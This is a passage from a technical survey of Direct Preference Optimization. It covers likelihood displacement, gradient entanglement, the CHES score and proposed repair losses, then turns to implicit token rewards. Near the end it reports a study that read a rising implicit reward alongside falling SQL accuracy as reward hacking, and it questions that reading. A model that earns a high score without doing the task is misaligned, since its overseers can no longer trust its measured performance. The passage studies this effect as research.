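| Each shared prefix token | 0 | 0 |
| First differing token | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Each shared suffix token | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 45 shared suffix tokens together | −0.9 | −1.8 |

With 45 suffix tokens, the decreases on those tokens cancel the gain, so the preferred answer's log-probability doesn't change, while the rejected answer's falls by 2.9. With a longer suffix, both fall. Each suffix token adds 0.02 to the margin, so the change that makes the correct text less likely also reduces the training loss.

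Fewer suffix tokens can cancel the gain at the differing token if the right number starts out more likely. In the original pens example, 14 had a probability of 0.9 and 16 had 0.02, so the gain would be only 0.12, and six suffix tokens like the ones above would cancel it. The gain also shrinks during training as the probability of the right number rises, so a preferred answer can become more likely at first and less likely later.

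### How much depends on the assumptions

In the worked example, training on the preferred answer raises the log-probability of each suffix token by 0.02, and training on the rejected answer lowers it by 0.04. The decrease is larger because the model is less certain of the token after the wrong number, and less certain tokens have larger gradients. But the full 0.04 decrease applies in the preferred context only if a training step changes both contexts' scores equally. If the two contexts had entirely separate parameters, the rejected answer would have no effect on the preferred context, and the suffix token there would gain 0.02.

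Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes. If half of the rejected push carried over, the two pushes would balance in this example. More generally, when there is only one alternative token, the suffix token falls if the share carried over is larger than

$$\frac{1 - p_w(v^*)}{1 - p_l(v^*)}$$

In a trained model, how much carries over depends largely on how similar the hidden states are in the two contexts, which the next section discusses.

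The other assumption, that the suffix token is more likely after the preferred context, is plausible when an error in the rejected answer makes the following text less natural. It can fail when the preferred answer has an unusual but correct word where the rejected answer has a common one, because the text after the common word may be easier to predict. If the suffix token has probability 0.8 after the right word and 0.9 after the wrong one, it gains 0.04 in the preferred answer and 0.02 in the rejected answer. A long suffix would then make both answers more likely, which is a problem if the purpose of training is to suppress the rejected answer.

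A suffix token can also gain probability even when it is already likelier after the preferred context. Suppose its probability is 0.5 there and 0.49 after the rejected context. After the preferred context, one rival has the remaining 0.5, and after the rejected context, a different token has the remaining 0.51. DPO strongly lowers the first rival, and the suffix token gains 0.245 as a result. The theorem rules this out by requiring that every alternative be no likelier after the preferred context than after the rejected one. That requirement is strict with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, so the theorem is best read as describing one common pattern.

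The length of the suffix matters less than the model's uncertainty about it. If a suffix token has probability 0.999 after the right number and 0.998 after the wrong one, its log-probability falls by only 0.000002, and it would take 450,000 such tokens to cancel a gain of 0.9. This bears on a problem that Fodeh and colleagues call gradient dilution, in which the gradient spreads over unimportant tokens. Their models wrote structured records in JSON, whose many brackets, quotation marks and repeated field names can still receive gradients after the first wrong label. In the correct records, the tokens that decided the score, such as labels and links between records, made up only 20.0% of the total for a collection of patient messages and 13.4% for a collection of scientific texts.

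These percentages probably overstate the problem, because a fine-tuned model is nearly certain of most brackets and field names. But Fodeh and colleagues also measured where the gradient went, and found that a visible share under DPO and related methods fell on punctuation and other formatting. That is better evidence of dilution than the token counts, although it doesn't show how much the misplaced gradient hurt the labels.

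They also describe a second effect, preferred-token erosion, which is likelihood displacement at a single token and doesn't depend on any assumption about the suffix. A training step can lower the overall loss while making a correct label less probable, if its other changes lower the loss by more than this one raises it. Rare labels are the most likely to be affected, because the model is often already unsure of them.

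The theorem doesn't cover a second difference like the one in the pens pair, but a similar calculation does. Suppose that at position 16 the model repeats whichever number it wrote in the sum, 14 or 16, with probability 0.99 and writes the other with probability 0.01. The 14 at position 16 then gains about 0.0004, compared with 0.12 at position 11, so almost all of the learning happens where the sum goes wrong.

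### The sentiment experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after supervised fine-tuning on the task. The prompt was a short statement such as "Happy mothers day mom xoxo." The preferred answer gave the right sentiment and the rejected answer gave the wrong one, in three formats. (For a statement with negative sentiment, the two answers swap places.)

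| Format | Preferred answer | Its log-probability | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | positive | rose | soon negative |
| Short suffix | It has a positive sentiment. | fell | positive |
| Long suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. | fell further | positive and higher |

The first result agrees with a separate calculation for one-token answers. If training updates only the last layer and several candidate tokens start out equally likely, the gradients for the preferred and rejected tokens have a negative inner product, so lowering the rejected token's probability helps raise the preferred token's.

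The short-suffix format differs from the single-token format in both its suffix and its shared prefix, "It has a", whose likelihood can also drift. Comparing the short and long suffixes is a better test of the suffix's effect because both formats have the same prefix and the same differing token. The preferred answer's likelihood fell further when four more identical words followed that token. The theorem predicts this, but the curves show totals for whole answers, so they can't confirm that the loss occurred in the suffix.

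For one pair in the long format, Yuan and colleagues also compared the gradients token by token. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative cosine, while those for identical tokens were much more similar, with some cosines close to 1. The cosine for "It has a" must be exactly 1 because the tokens and contexts are the same, so only the identical tokens after the difference are informative. High similarity for those tokens supports the assumption that a training step moves both contexts together. It doesn't test the other assumption, because a cosine doesn't show which gradient is longer.

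Other training pairs could also have contributed. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one DPO step on a single pair. The preferred answer and another with a similar meaning became more likely, the rejected answer became less likely, and the probabilities of unrelated answers hardly changed. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many preferred answers became less likely. The researchers attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between answers, which allow an update for one pair to change the probabilities in another.

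This is consistent with the theorem that a single pair can lower the probability of its own preferred answer if the suffix is long and uncertain enough. But it means a fall observed in ordinary training can't be attributed to the shared suffix alone. Such effects are especially likely in the sentiment experiment, because every prompt in a format has the same two candidate answers and only their order of preference changes.

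### Normalised gradients and sparse masks

Yuan and colleagues suggest two designs to reduce entanglement. The first, Normalized Preference Optimization, divides each answer's gradient by its own length before subtracting. With $\cos\phi$ for the cosine between the gradients, the changes become

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|\,(1 - \cos\phi), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \propto -\|g_l\|\,(1 - \cos\phi)$$

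The cosine between the gradients is never more than 1, so to first order the preferred answer's probability can't fall and the rejected answer's can't rise, whatever their lengths. In the worked example with 45 suffix tokens, this would turn a change of zero into a rise. But progress is slow when the answers are similar. At a cosine of 0.9, each answer's probability changes only a tenth as much as it would if the gradients were at right angles.

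Normalising the gradients also stops them from cancelling on the shared prefix, where each token now has the coefficient $1/\|g_w\| - 1/\|g_l\|$. When plain DPO would lower the probability of both answers, $g_l$ has the larger norm, so the prefix is pushed up. The prefix is pushed down when plain DPO would raise both. The upward push is probably helpful in a correct solution, but the downward push has the same drawback as the one SimPO produces when the preferred answer is longer.

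*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) uses a related but simpler rule. It multiplies only the rejected answer's gradient by a gate, a number that drops below one when that answer has become very unlikely. The preferred answer then rises as long as the inner product is less than $\|g_w\|^2$ divided by the gate. If the worked example had 90 suffix tokens, plain DPO would lower the preferred answer by 0.9, while any gate below about 0.71 would raise it. Because the gate weakens the rejected answer's downward push, the prefix again gets a net upward push.

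The second design from Yuan and colleagues, Sparse Preference Optimization, uses a mask to limit the loss to a small number of tokens. The mask is meant to keep tokens such as "positive" and "negative", whose gradients already point in different directions, and drop the identical ones that cause the entanglement. In the worked example, a perfect mask would leave a gain of 0.9 for the preferred answer and a drop of 1.1 for the rejected one, regardless of the suffix's length. *GAW-PO* is a softer version of this idea that gives smaller weights to rejected tokens whose penalty would work against the preferred answer.

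## When does the preferred answer become less likely, and can a whole-answer loss prevent it?

The preferred answer can become less likely even when the two answers have no tokens in common. Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as a decrease in the average log-probability of the preferred answers from before training to after it, even though the loss has also decreased. A drop from a peak during training is not enough. For example, *ACPO* (2026) reports a DPO run on models that read images and text in which the implicit reward of the preferred answers first rose and then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. Because the reward of the preferred answers was still positive, they were still more likely than under the reference model.

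Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, if the preferred answer is "The answer is 14.", a shift of probability to "There are 14 pens." does no harm because the number is the same, but a shift to "The answer is 18." makes the model more likely to give a wrong answer.

### Prefer No over Never, and Yes rises

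Razin and colleagues tested for displacement in the simplest setting they could construct. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in a single token. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO separately on each of ten prompts, using one pair of tokens per prompt. The table gives the preferred token's starting probability and its lowest probability during training, both averaged over the ten runs.

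| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

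Displacement can therefore occur with short answers, no shared tokens, and few training pairs. It also occurred without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO instead of DPO. The displacement was mostly benign when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but catastrophic when they had similar meanings.

These results seem to contradict the calculation in the previous section, where the preferred token always gained at the first difference. That calculation let training change each token's score independently. In a real network, a token's score is the inner product of the hidden state $h$, the network's internal vector for the context, and a vector $W_z$ that belongs to the token $z$. If a training step changes both, the preferred token's log-probability changes in proportion to

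$$\|h\|^2\,(1 - p_+ + p_-) + \langle W_+ - \bar W,\ W_+ - W_- \rangle$$

where the plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected tokens and $\bar W$ is the average token vector, weighted by probability. The first part is the earlier result and is never negative. The second part comes from moving the hidden state in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, and it can be negative.

Suppose the token vectors differ in only one coordinate, which is 1 for No, 2 for Never and −1 for Yes. The direction $W_+ - W_-$ is −1 in that coordinate. Moving the hidden state one unit in this direction lowers the score of No by 1 and of Never by 2, and raises the score of Yes by 1. No gains 1 relative to Never, as the loss requires, but Yes gains 2 relative to No. This happens because No lies between Yes and Never, so moving away from Never also means moving towards Yes.

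### The CHES score

For longer answers, displacement also depends on how similar the hidden states are across positions. Razin and colleagues summarise this in the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the preferred answer's tokens, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

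The first term measures how much lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the preferred answer's. The second measures how much the preferred answer's own update raises its probability. A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. The formula has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, but it uses summed hidden states instead of gradients, so computing it takes only one forward pass. CHES is an approximation. The underlying theorem gives every pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2, and CHES sets them all to one because most turned out to be positive.

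For two answers with a shared prefix, split the sums. Let $p$ be the sum of the hidden states common to both answers, and let $a$ and $b$ be the sums over the rest of the preferred and rejected answers. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle p+a,\ p+b \rangle - \langle p+a,\ p+a \rangle = \langle p+a,\ b-a \rangle$$

In the pens example, $p$ contains 11 states, one more than the number of prefix tokens, because the model predicts both 14 and 16 from the same state. The sums $a$ and $b$ each contain six states.

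Nearly identical answers do not always have a high CHES score. If the answers differ only in their last token, $a$, $b$ and the score are all zero. The same holds for one-token answers, so CHES does not explain the No and Never result, which comes entirely from the token vectors. The score is also close to zero when the answers have equal length and their hidden states soon become similar again after the difference.

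The prefix's contribution, $\|p\|^2$, has cancelled, but $p$ still multiplies the difference $b - a$, so the score is sensitive to small differences in answer length. Suppose every hidden state has norm 1, any two have an inner product of 0.5, and the answers share 100 states.

| Further states, preferred answer | Further states, rejected answer | CHES |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | −25 |
| 50 | 60 | +725 |
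| 60 | 50 | −830 |

Without the 100 shared states, the score in the second row would be only +225. Part of this amplification arises only because the coefficients are set to one. For tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty, the exact coefficients are close to zero, so a long but predictable prefix matters less than CHES implies.

### Why edit distance failed to predict displacement

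Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with GPT-4-rated answers from various language models. They ranked the pairs by score and took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They then ran DPO three times on each subset separately. As the subsets' CHES scores increased, the change in the preferred answers' log-probability went from a rise on the lowest-scoring pairs to a severe drop on the highest-scoring pairs.

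They repeated the test with two other measures of similarity, the inner product of the answers' last hidden states and the edit distance between the answers. Neither predicted displacement, although the developers of DPO-Positive, a modified DPO loss discussed below, had proposed edit distance as a sign of it. In almost all of these subsets, including those with the most similar wording, the preferred answers became more likely on average.

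This result can be reconciled with the theory that identical tokens after a difference pull the preferred answer down, because the theory requires the suffix to be long and the model to be unsure of it, and edit distance measures neither. Two answers with a small edit distance may differ only at the end, or share a suffix that the model predicts confidently. UltraFeedback pairs are also seldom copies with one token changed, so the test provides little evidence about that case.

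A more basic limitation of edit distance is that it stays the same when the preferred and rejected answers swap places, even though displacement changes. As discussed in the previous section, when a pair has a long uncertain suffix, both answers become less likely if the suffix is more likely after the preferred token, and both may become more likely if the suffix is more likely after the rejected token. CHES does change with the swap, and for nearly identical answers the swap roughly negates it.

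It is less clear how much of CHES's success comes from hidden states and how much from length. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, and low-scoring pairs a longer preferred one. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so each extra rejected token tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues did not compare CHES with the difference in length, the obvious check.

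### Where the lost probability goes

When both answers become less likely, others must become more likely, but the DPO loss does not specify which. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes one account, the squeezing effect, from Ren's earlier work with Danica Sutherland. A training step that only lowers a rejected token reduces that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely alternative therefore gains most, and unlikely ones can lose probability even though the loss does not target them.

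For example, suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last is the rejected one. A step of size one changes these to 0.683, 0.253, 0.062 and 0.002, so only the first token becomes more likely. The effect is stronger when the rejected token was already unlikely, because it has little probability to lose and the step mostly moves probability among the other tokens.

DPO also raises a preferred token, and in the same context the two reshufflings cancel. So for nearly identical answers, the squeezing effect can't arise directly in the shared prefix or at the first differing token. It can only build up after that token, where the contexts differ. Ren confirmed this buildup using a small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. The preferred and rejected sequences were random and equally long, so there was nothing to learn, yet training on both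 made the predictions more concentrated on a few tokens. Training on the preferred sequences alone made the predictions flatter.

It is harder to say how much this one-step account explains about full DPO training. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the answers that a model gave at the end of training and measured whether earlier updates had moved the model towards those answers. On new prompts from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for training, most of the movement came from the push up on preferred answers, and the push down on rejected answers had no clear effect on direction. On prompts from a different collection, the push down at first moved the model away from its final answers, and moved it towards them only later.

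The tokens in an answer can lose probability very unevenly. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and recorded how each token's log-probability changed. Most changes lay between −2.5 and +2.5, but the largest drop in an answer was typically around 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely. A few such tokens can account for most of an answer's decline. This may be why DPO often improves a model's writing while its preferred answers become less likely.

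### Changing the balance between the two answers

To first order, a whole-answer loss can always stop the preferred answer from falling, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show this by writing the training step of almost any preference loss as $d_w g_w - d_l g_l$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The losses differ only in the numbers $d_w$ and $d_l$. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the gradients and is positive, the preferred answer doesn't fall and the rejected answer doesn't rise as long as

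$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \ \le\ \frac{d_w}{d_l} \ \le\ \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

If $d_w/d_l$ is below this range, both answers become less likely, and if it is above, both become more likely. DPO fixes the ratio at one, which gives the gradient entanglement condition from the previous section. Other losses can change the ratio, but the range is narrow when the answers are similar.

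The oldest repair raises $d_w$. Adding a fine-tuning term for the preferred answer does this at every step. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, does it only when the preferred answer has fallen below its reference probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta m - \beta\lambda \max\big(0,\ -s(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

While the penalty is active, the ratio is $1 + \lambda$ instead of one. Like the fine-tuning term, the penalty pushes up the probability of the shared prefix.

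Im and colleagues compared these repairs with their own, N-DPO, which holds the combined probability of the two answers steady. It averages log-probabilities over tokens, so that $\bar\pi$ is an answer's probability per token, and adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

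If the total has fallen, the penalty raises the probability of the tokens in both answers, most strongly for the least likely tokens. The contributions from the two answers add up on a shared prefix. The table shows results after training on UltraFeedback. The win rate is the length-corrected one from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with GPT-4's. The other columns show the average change, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

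| Method | Llama-3.1-8B win rate (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, other tests | Mistral-7B win rate (%) | Mistral-7B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | – | 18.2 | – |
| DPO | 21.7 | −3.3 | 23.7 | −2.8 |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | 4.1 | +0.5 | 20.1 | +3.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 15.9 | +1.4 | 18.2 | +0.8 |
| N-DPO | 25.0 | +3.0 | 25.5 | −1.0 |

Adding a fine-tuning term to raise the preferred answer's likelihood protected general ability but lost much of DPO's gain in writing quality. With this term, the Llama model ranked only 37.7% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. A result that poor may reflect badly chosen settings as much as the method, but it shows that a model can keep the preferred answer likely without learning the preference.

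DPO-Shift weakens the push on the rejected answer instead. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor $f$ below one, so the ratio becomes $1/f$. Compared with a DPO step, the preferred answer's log-probability gains an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$. The ranking of the pair changes in proportion to

$$(1-f)\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

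The first quantity was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, and the second was negative for 81.7%. The method therefore usually makes the preferred answer more likely and slows the growth of the margin. In the previous section's example with 45 suffix tokens, DPO left the preferred answer unchanged and lowered the rejected one by 2.9. Ignoring the prefix, $f = 0.9$ would raise the preferred answer by about 0.13 and lower the rejected one by about 2.48, so the margin would grow by 2.61 instead of 2.9. Yang and colleagues recommend a factor close to one for this reason.

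The DPO-Shift paper attributes displacement to similar answers and gives an example pair from UltraFeedback in which both answers are "Female." Under plain DPO, that pair can't contribute to displacement, because the terms for identical answers cancel in the loss. Under DPO-Shift, the same pair makes "Female." more likely.

Other losses drop the common margin and treat each answer separately. In DIL-BCE, the push on the preferred answer depends only on that answer's log-ratio and weakens as it rises, and the push on the rejected answer weakens as its own log-ratio falls. Chen and colleagues found that DIL-BCE mostly stayed inside the range above, but that DDRO, which also treats the answers separately, could leave it. They therefore propose reward calibration, which rescales the two gradients during training to keep $d_w/d_l$ near $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the middle of the range. This gives the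 two answers equally strong pushes, as in Normalized Preference Optimization.

Calibration raised the average score of a Mistral-7B model trained with DPO from 24.3 to 36.4 on six tests. But the uncalibrated model's training had evidently failed, since it scored 22.7% on a multiple-choice science test, about what guessing would give. With SimPO, where training had gone well, calibration moved the average only from 36.36 to 36.37. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with DPO, the gain was 0.5 points. Calibration looks useful for protecting against a failed run, but there is little sign that it improves a successful one.

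### Leaving pairs out

Another option is to keep the loss and remove the pairs that cause displacement. In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. This worked better than training on all the pairs with an added fine-tuning term. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but the harm returned when they kept more.

Discarding at least 85% of the data is a large loss, and some discarded pairs may be informative. A pair that differs in one wrong number shows exactly where the error is, whatever its score. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and includes them in a curriculum, a planned order of training examples. On UltraFeedback with LLaMA-3-8B, this method outperformed both DPO-Positive and an added likelihood term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*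 (2026) also keeps such pairs, but it applies no margin loss to them and uses them only as comparisons to judge whether a change improves the model.

### Changing the penalty for leaving the reference model

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty in DPO's derivation for moving away from the reference model, which might be expected to prevent displacement, can't protect good behaviour selectively. Suppose the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under mild assumptions, if DPO's best solution improves on the reference model where it is poor, it must do worse where it is ideal, because the penalty is equally strong on both sets of prompts. The theorem also covers IPO and versions of DPO that replace the KL divergence with another convex measure of distance.

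Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the shape of the penalty. An f-divergence applies a function $f$ to the ratio $t$ between an answer's new and reference probabilities, and for the KL divergence $f(t) = t \log t$. The DPO loss involves only the answers in the training set, so it is the same whether the penalty covers all possible answers or only those. If the penalty covers only those answers, and some unseen answer has at least as high a reward, the best solution reduces the probability of every answer in the training set to at most $c$ times its reference value, where $c$ is the value of $t$ at which $f$ is lowest. For the KL divergence, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 37%. Avoiding this requires an $f$ whose lowest point is at $t = 1$ or above.

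Pipano and colleagues choose $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at $t = 1$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, replaces each answer's log-ratio $s$ in DPO with $s\,e^{-s}$. In effect, each answer gets its own beta, which doubles when the answer's probability halves. They expect the larger beta to keep a preferred answer closer to the reference model when its probability is falling.

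The formula suggests a second reason why the loss might help. With $\beta = 0.01$, the paper's setting, and an unchanged preferred answer, DPO has to lower the rejected answer's log-probability by 500 before $\beta m$ reaches 5 and the updates nearly stop. SquaredPO reaches the same point after a drop of about 4.7, so it changes both answers' log-probabilities much less. However, the gradients from the shared prefix no longer cancel, because the two answers have different coefficients once their log-ratios differ.

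Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data continued to do so in each of the next three passes. Under SquaredPO, only 4.21% did.

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate (%) | SquaredPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

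SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training but barely improved on the untrained model, and DPO did at least as well after a single pass. Preferred answers still became less likely under SquaredPO, though by less. A loss must have its lowest point at one or above to rule out displacement, but Pipano and colleagues have not proved that this is sufficient.

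## Can token-level rewards be recovered from whole-answer preferences?

Preferences between whole answers can at best determine each answer's total reward, up to a constant for the prompt. Many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the same preferences. DPO produces one such division, called the implicit rewards. Researchers have used these to look for faulty tokens and to give more frequent rewards in reinforcement learning.

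### The model's logits as a Q-function

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues treat writing an answer as a sequence of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the next state is $s_t$ with $a_t$ appended. Each token can earn a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and a labeller's choice between two answers depends on the difference between their total rewards.

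A Q-function gives the value of taking an action and then acting as well as possible. Here that value also allows for the penalty for leaving the reference model. The value of a state, $V^*$, is a smoothed maximum over the possible next tokens, which is why this is called a soft Q-function:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

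The second formula is a softmax, which is also how a language model converts its logits into probabilities. The logits multiplied by $\beta$ are therefore the Q-values of some token reward for which the model is already optimal.

The value of a choice consists of its own reward, a reference term and the value of the next state:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

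Combining this with the softmax gives the implicit reward of a token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

When these are added up over an answer, every intermediate $V^*$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value at the end is zero, so only the value at the start remains:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_1) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

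The starting value depends only on the prompt and cancels between two answers, which leaves the DPO loss.

The pens example shows why this looks promising. Suppose $\beta = 1$, and a checker gives a reward of 1 on the last token if the final answer is 14 and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the reference model writes 14 after "12 + 2 =" with probability 0.9 and always repeats its sum in the last sentence. The value just before position 11 is $\log(0.9e + 0.1)$, or about 0.935. It becomes 1 after 14 and 0 after 16. The ideal implicit reward is therefore about +0.065 for 14, −0.935 for 16, and zero for every later token in both answers. It falls on the token that determines the final answer, even though the checker gives its reward at the end.

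### What the derivation proves

The example assumes that training has reached the exact optimum. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token reward, in the sense that some language model has implicit rewards that lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. They note that how close a trained model comes to the true reward depends on the training data.

Even unlimited data would leave the original token rewards undetermined. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state that is zero at the start and the end of an answer, and define

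$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The added terms telescope, so each answer's total reward and all preferences stay the same. A reward of 1 on the last of 17 tokens produces the same labels as a reward of 1/17 on each token. Rafailov and colleagues' implicit reward is the version with $\Phi = V^*$, apart from the constant for the prompt. It credits a token for improving the answer's expected outcome, which may differ from what the labeller objected to.

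With a limited number of pairs, the implicit rewards are uncertain too. A model can add 5 to the margin on the pens pair by making "16" less likely at position 11, by making it less likely at position 16, or by making "The" less likely after the wrong sum. The loss is the same in all three cases.

The shared prefix cancels in the margin, so the pair provides no information about the rewards of the prefix tokens. If the trained model later shows an implicit reward of +0.3 on the token 12 at position 5, that reward must come from other pairs whose answers diverge earlier, or from drift through shared parameters.

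The same gap appears in the theory of Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*. They assume that a token's reward is a linear function of known features $\phi(s,a)$, and they bound how far a policy trained on the estimated reward falls short of the best one. The bound shrinks as the pairs cover more directions in the matrix

$$\Sigma = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \Delta\Delta^\top + \lambda I, \qquad \Delta = \sum_t \phi(s^w_t,a^w_t) - \sum_t \phi(s^l_t,a^l_t)$$

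The features of a shared prefix cancel in $\Delta$, so training does not reduce uncertainty about a feature that occurs only in shared prefixes, however many pairs there are.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to find the best answer. With a vocabulary of $K$ tokens and answers of $H$ tokens, learning from whole-answer rewards can take $K^H$ trials. Token rewards reduce this to at most $K^{\xi+1}$ if some answer has a probability of at least $K^{-\xi}$ under the ideal policy. But the proof requires the correct token rewards to be known already, so it doesn't show that they can be recovered from preferences.

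Another exact result comes from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. Let $r_\theta(y)$ be the implicit reward of a whole answer. The sum of the token rewards up to position $t$ is then

$$\sum_{i \le t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\big]$$

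The right-hand side is a soft average of the whole-answer reward over the reference model's possible continuations. It lies between the ordinary average and the maximum, and moves towards the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. Partial answers therefore get scores consistent with those of complete answers, without step labels. However, the identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, because $r_\theta$ is the model's own reward. If that reward is wrong about which answers are good, the partial scores will be wrong in the same way.

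### Do implicit rewards find the faulty tokens?

Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation and introduced two errors, changing the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The erroneous words stood out in the implicit rewards, while the other tokens kept similar values.

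The tokens before "250" have the same context in both summaries, so their implicit rewards had to be identical. The later tokens are informative because the model still singled out the second error in text that already contained the first. Rafailov and colleagues describe the check as qualitative and do not count how often it succeeds.

They also used beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most likely ones. According to their theory, searching for likely text under a DPO model amounts to searching for high-reward text. Keeping five partial answers improved the win rate against the preferred summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more made the summaries very long and lowered the win rate, so the wider search was exploiting flaws in the reward.

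Yuan and colleagues ran a larger test in mathematics. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on right and wrong solutions, then used the implicit rewards to choose among up to 64 new solutions to each problem, scoring each solution by its worst step. This method beat their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which estimates the quality of each step by sampling many continuations. Collecting data by sampling continuations took 38.8 times as much computation as training a model on whole-answer labels. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to their method did not improve the results further.

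The rewards are therefore useful for choosing between solutions, but this test doesn't show whether the lowest-scoring step is usually the faulty one. Yuan and colleagues also found that they could leave out the reference model with little or no loss of accuracy, so some of the success may come from the trained model's confidence in each step rather than from the log-ratio that the theory is about.

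The evidence from database queries is less favourable. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models to translate questions into SQL database queries. DPO reduced the accuracy of six models when the training answers contained only the query, but improved all ten when the answers also contained written reasoning.

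In one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy without written reasoning peaked and then fell while the average implicit reward of the model's own answers kept rising. The share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. In one such query, a wrong token that never occurred in the training data received an exceptionally high reward. With written reasoning, the reward levelled off when accuracy did.

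Liu and colleagues interpret the rising reward as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task well. But averaged over answers that the trained model samples itself, the implicit reward is simply

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

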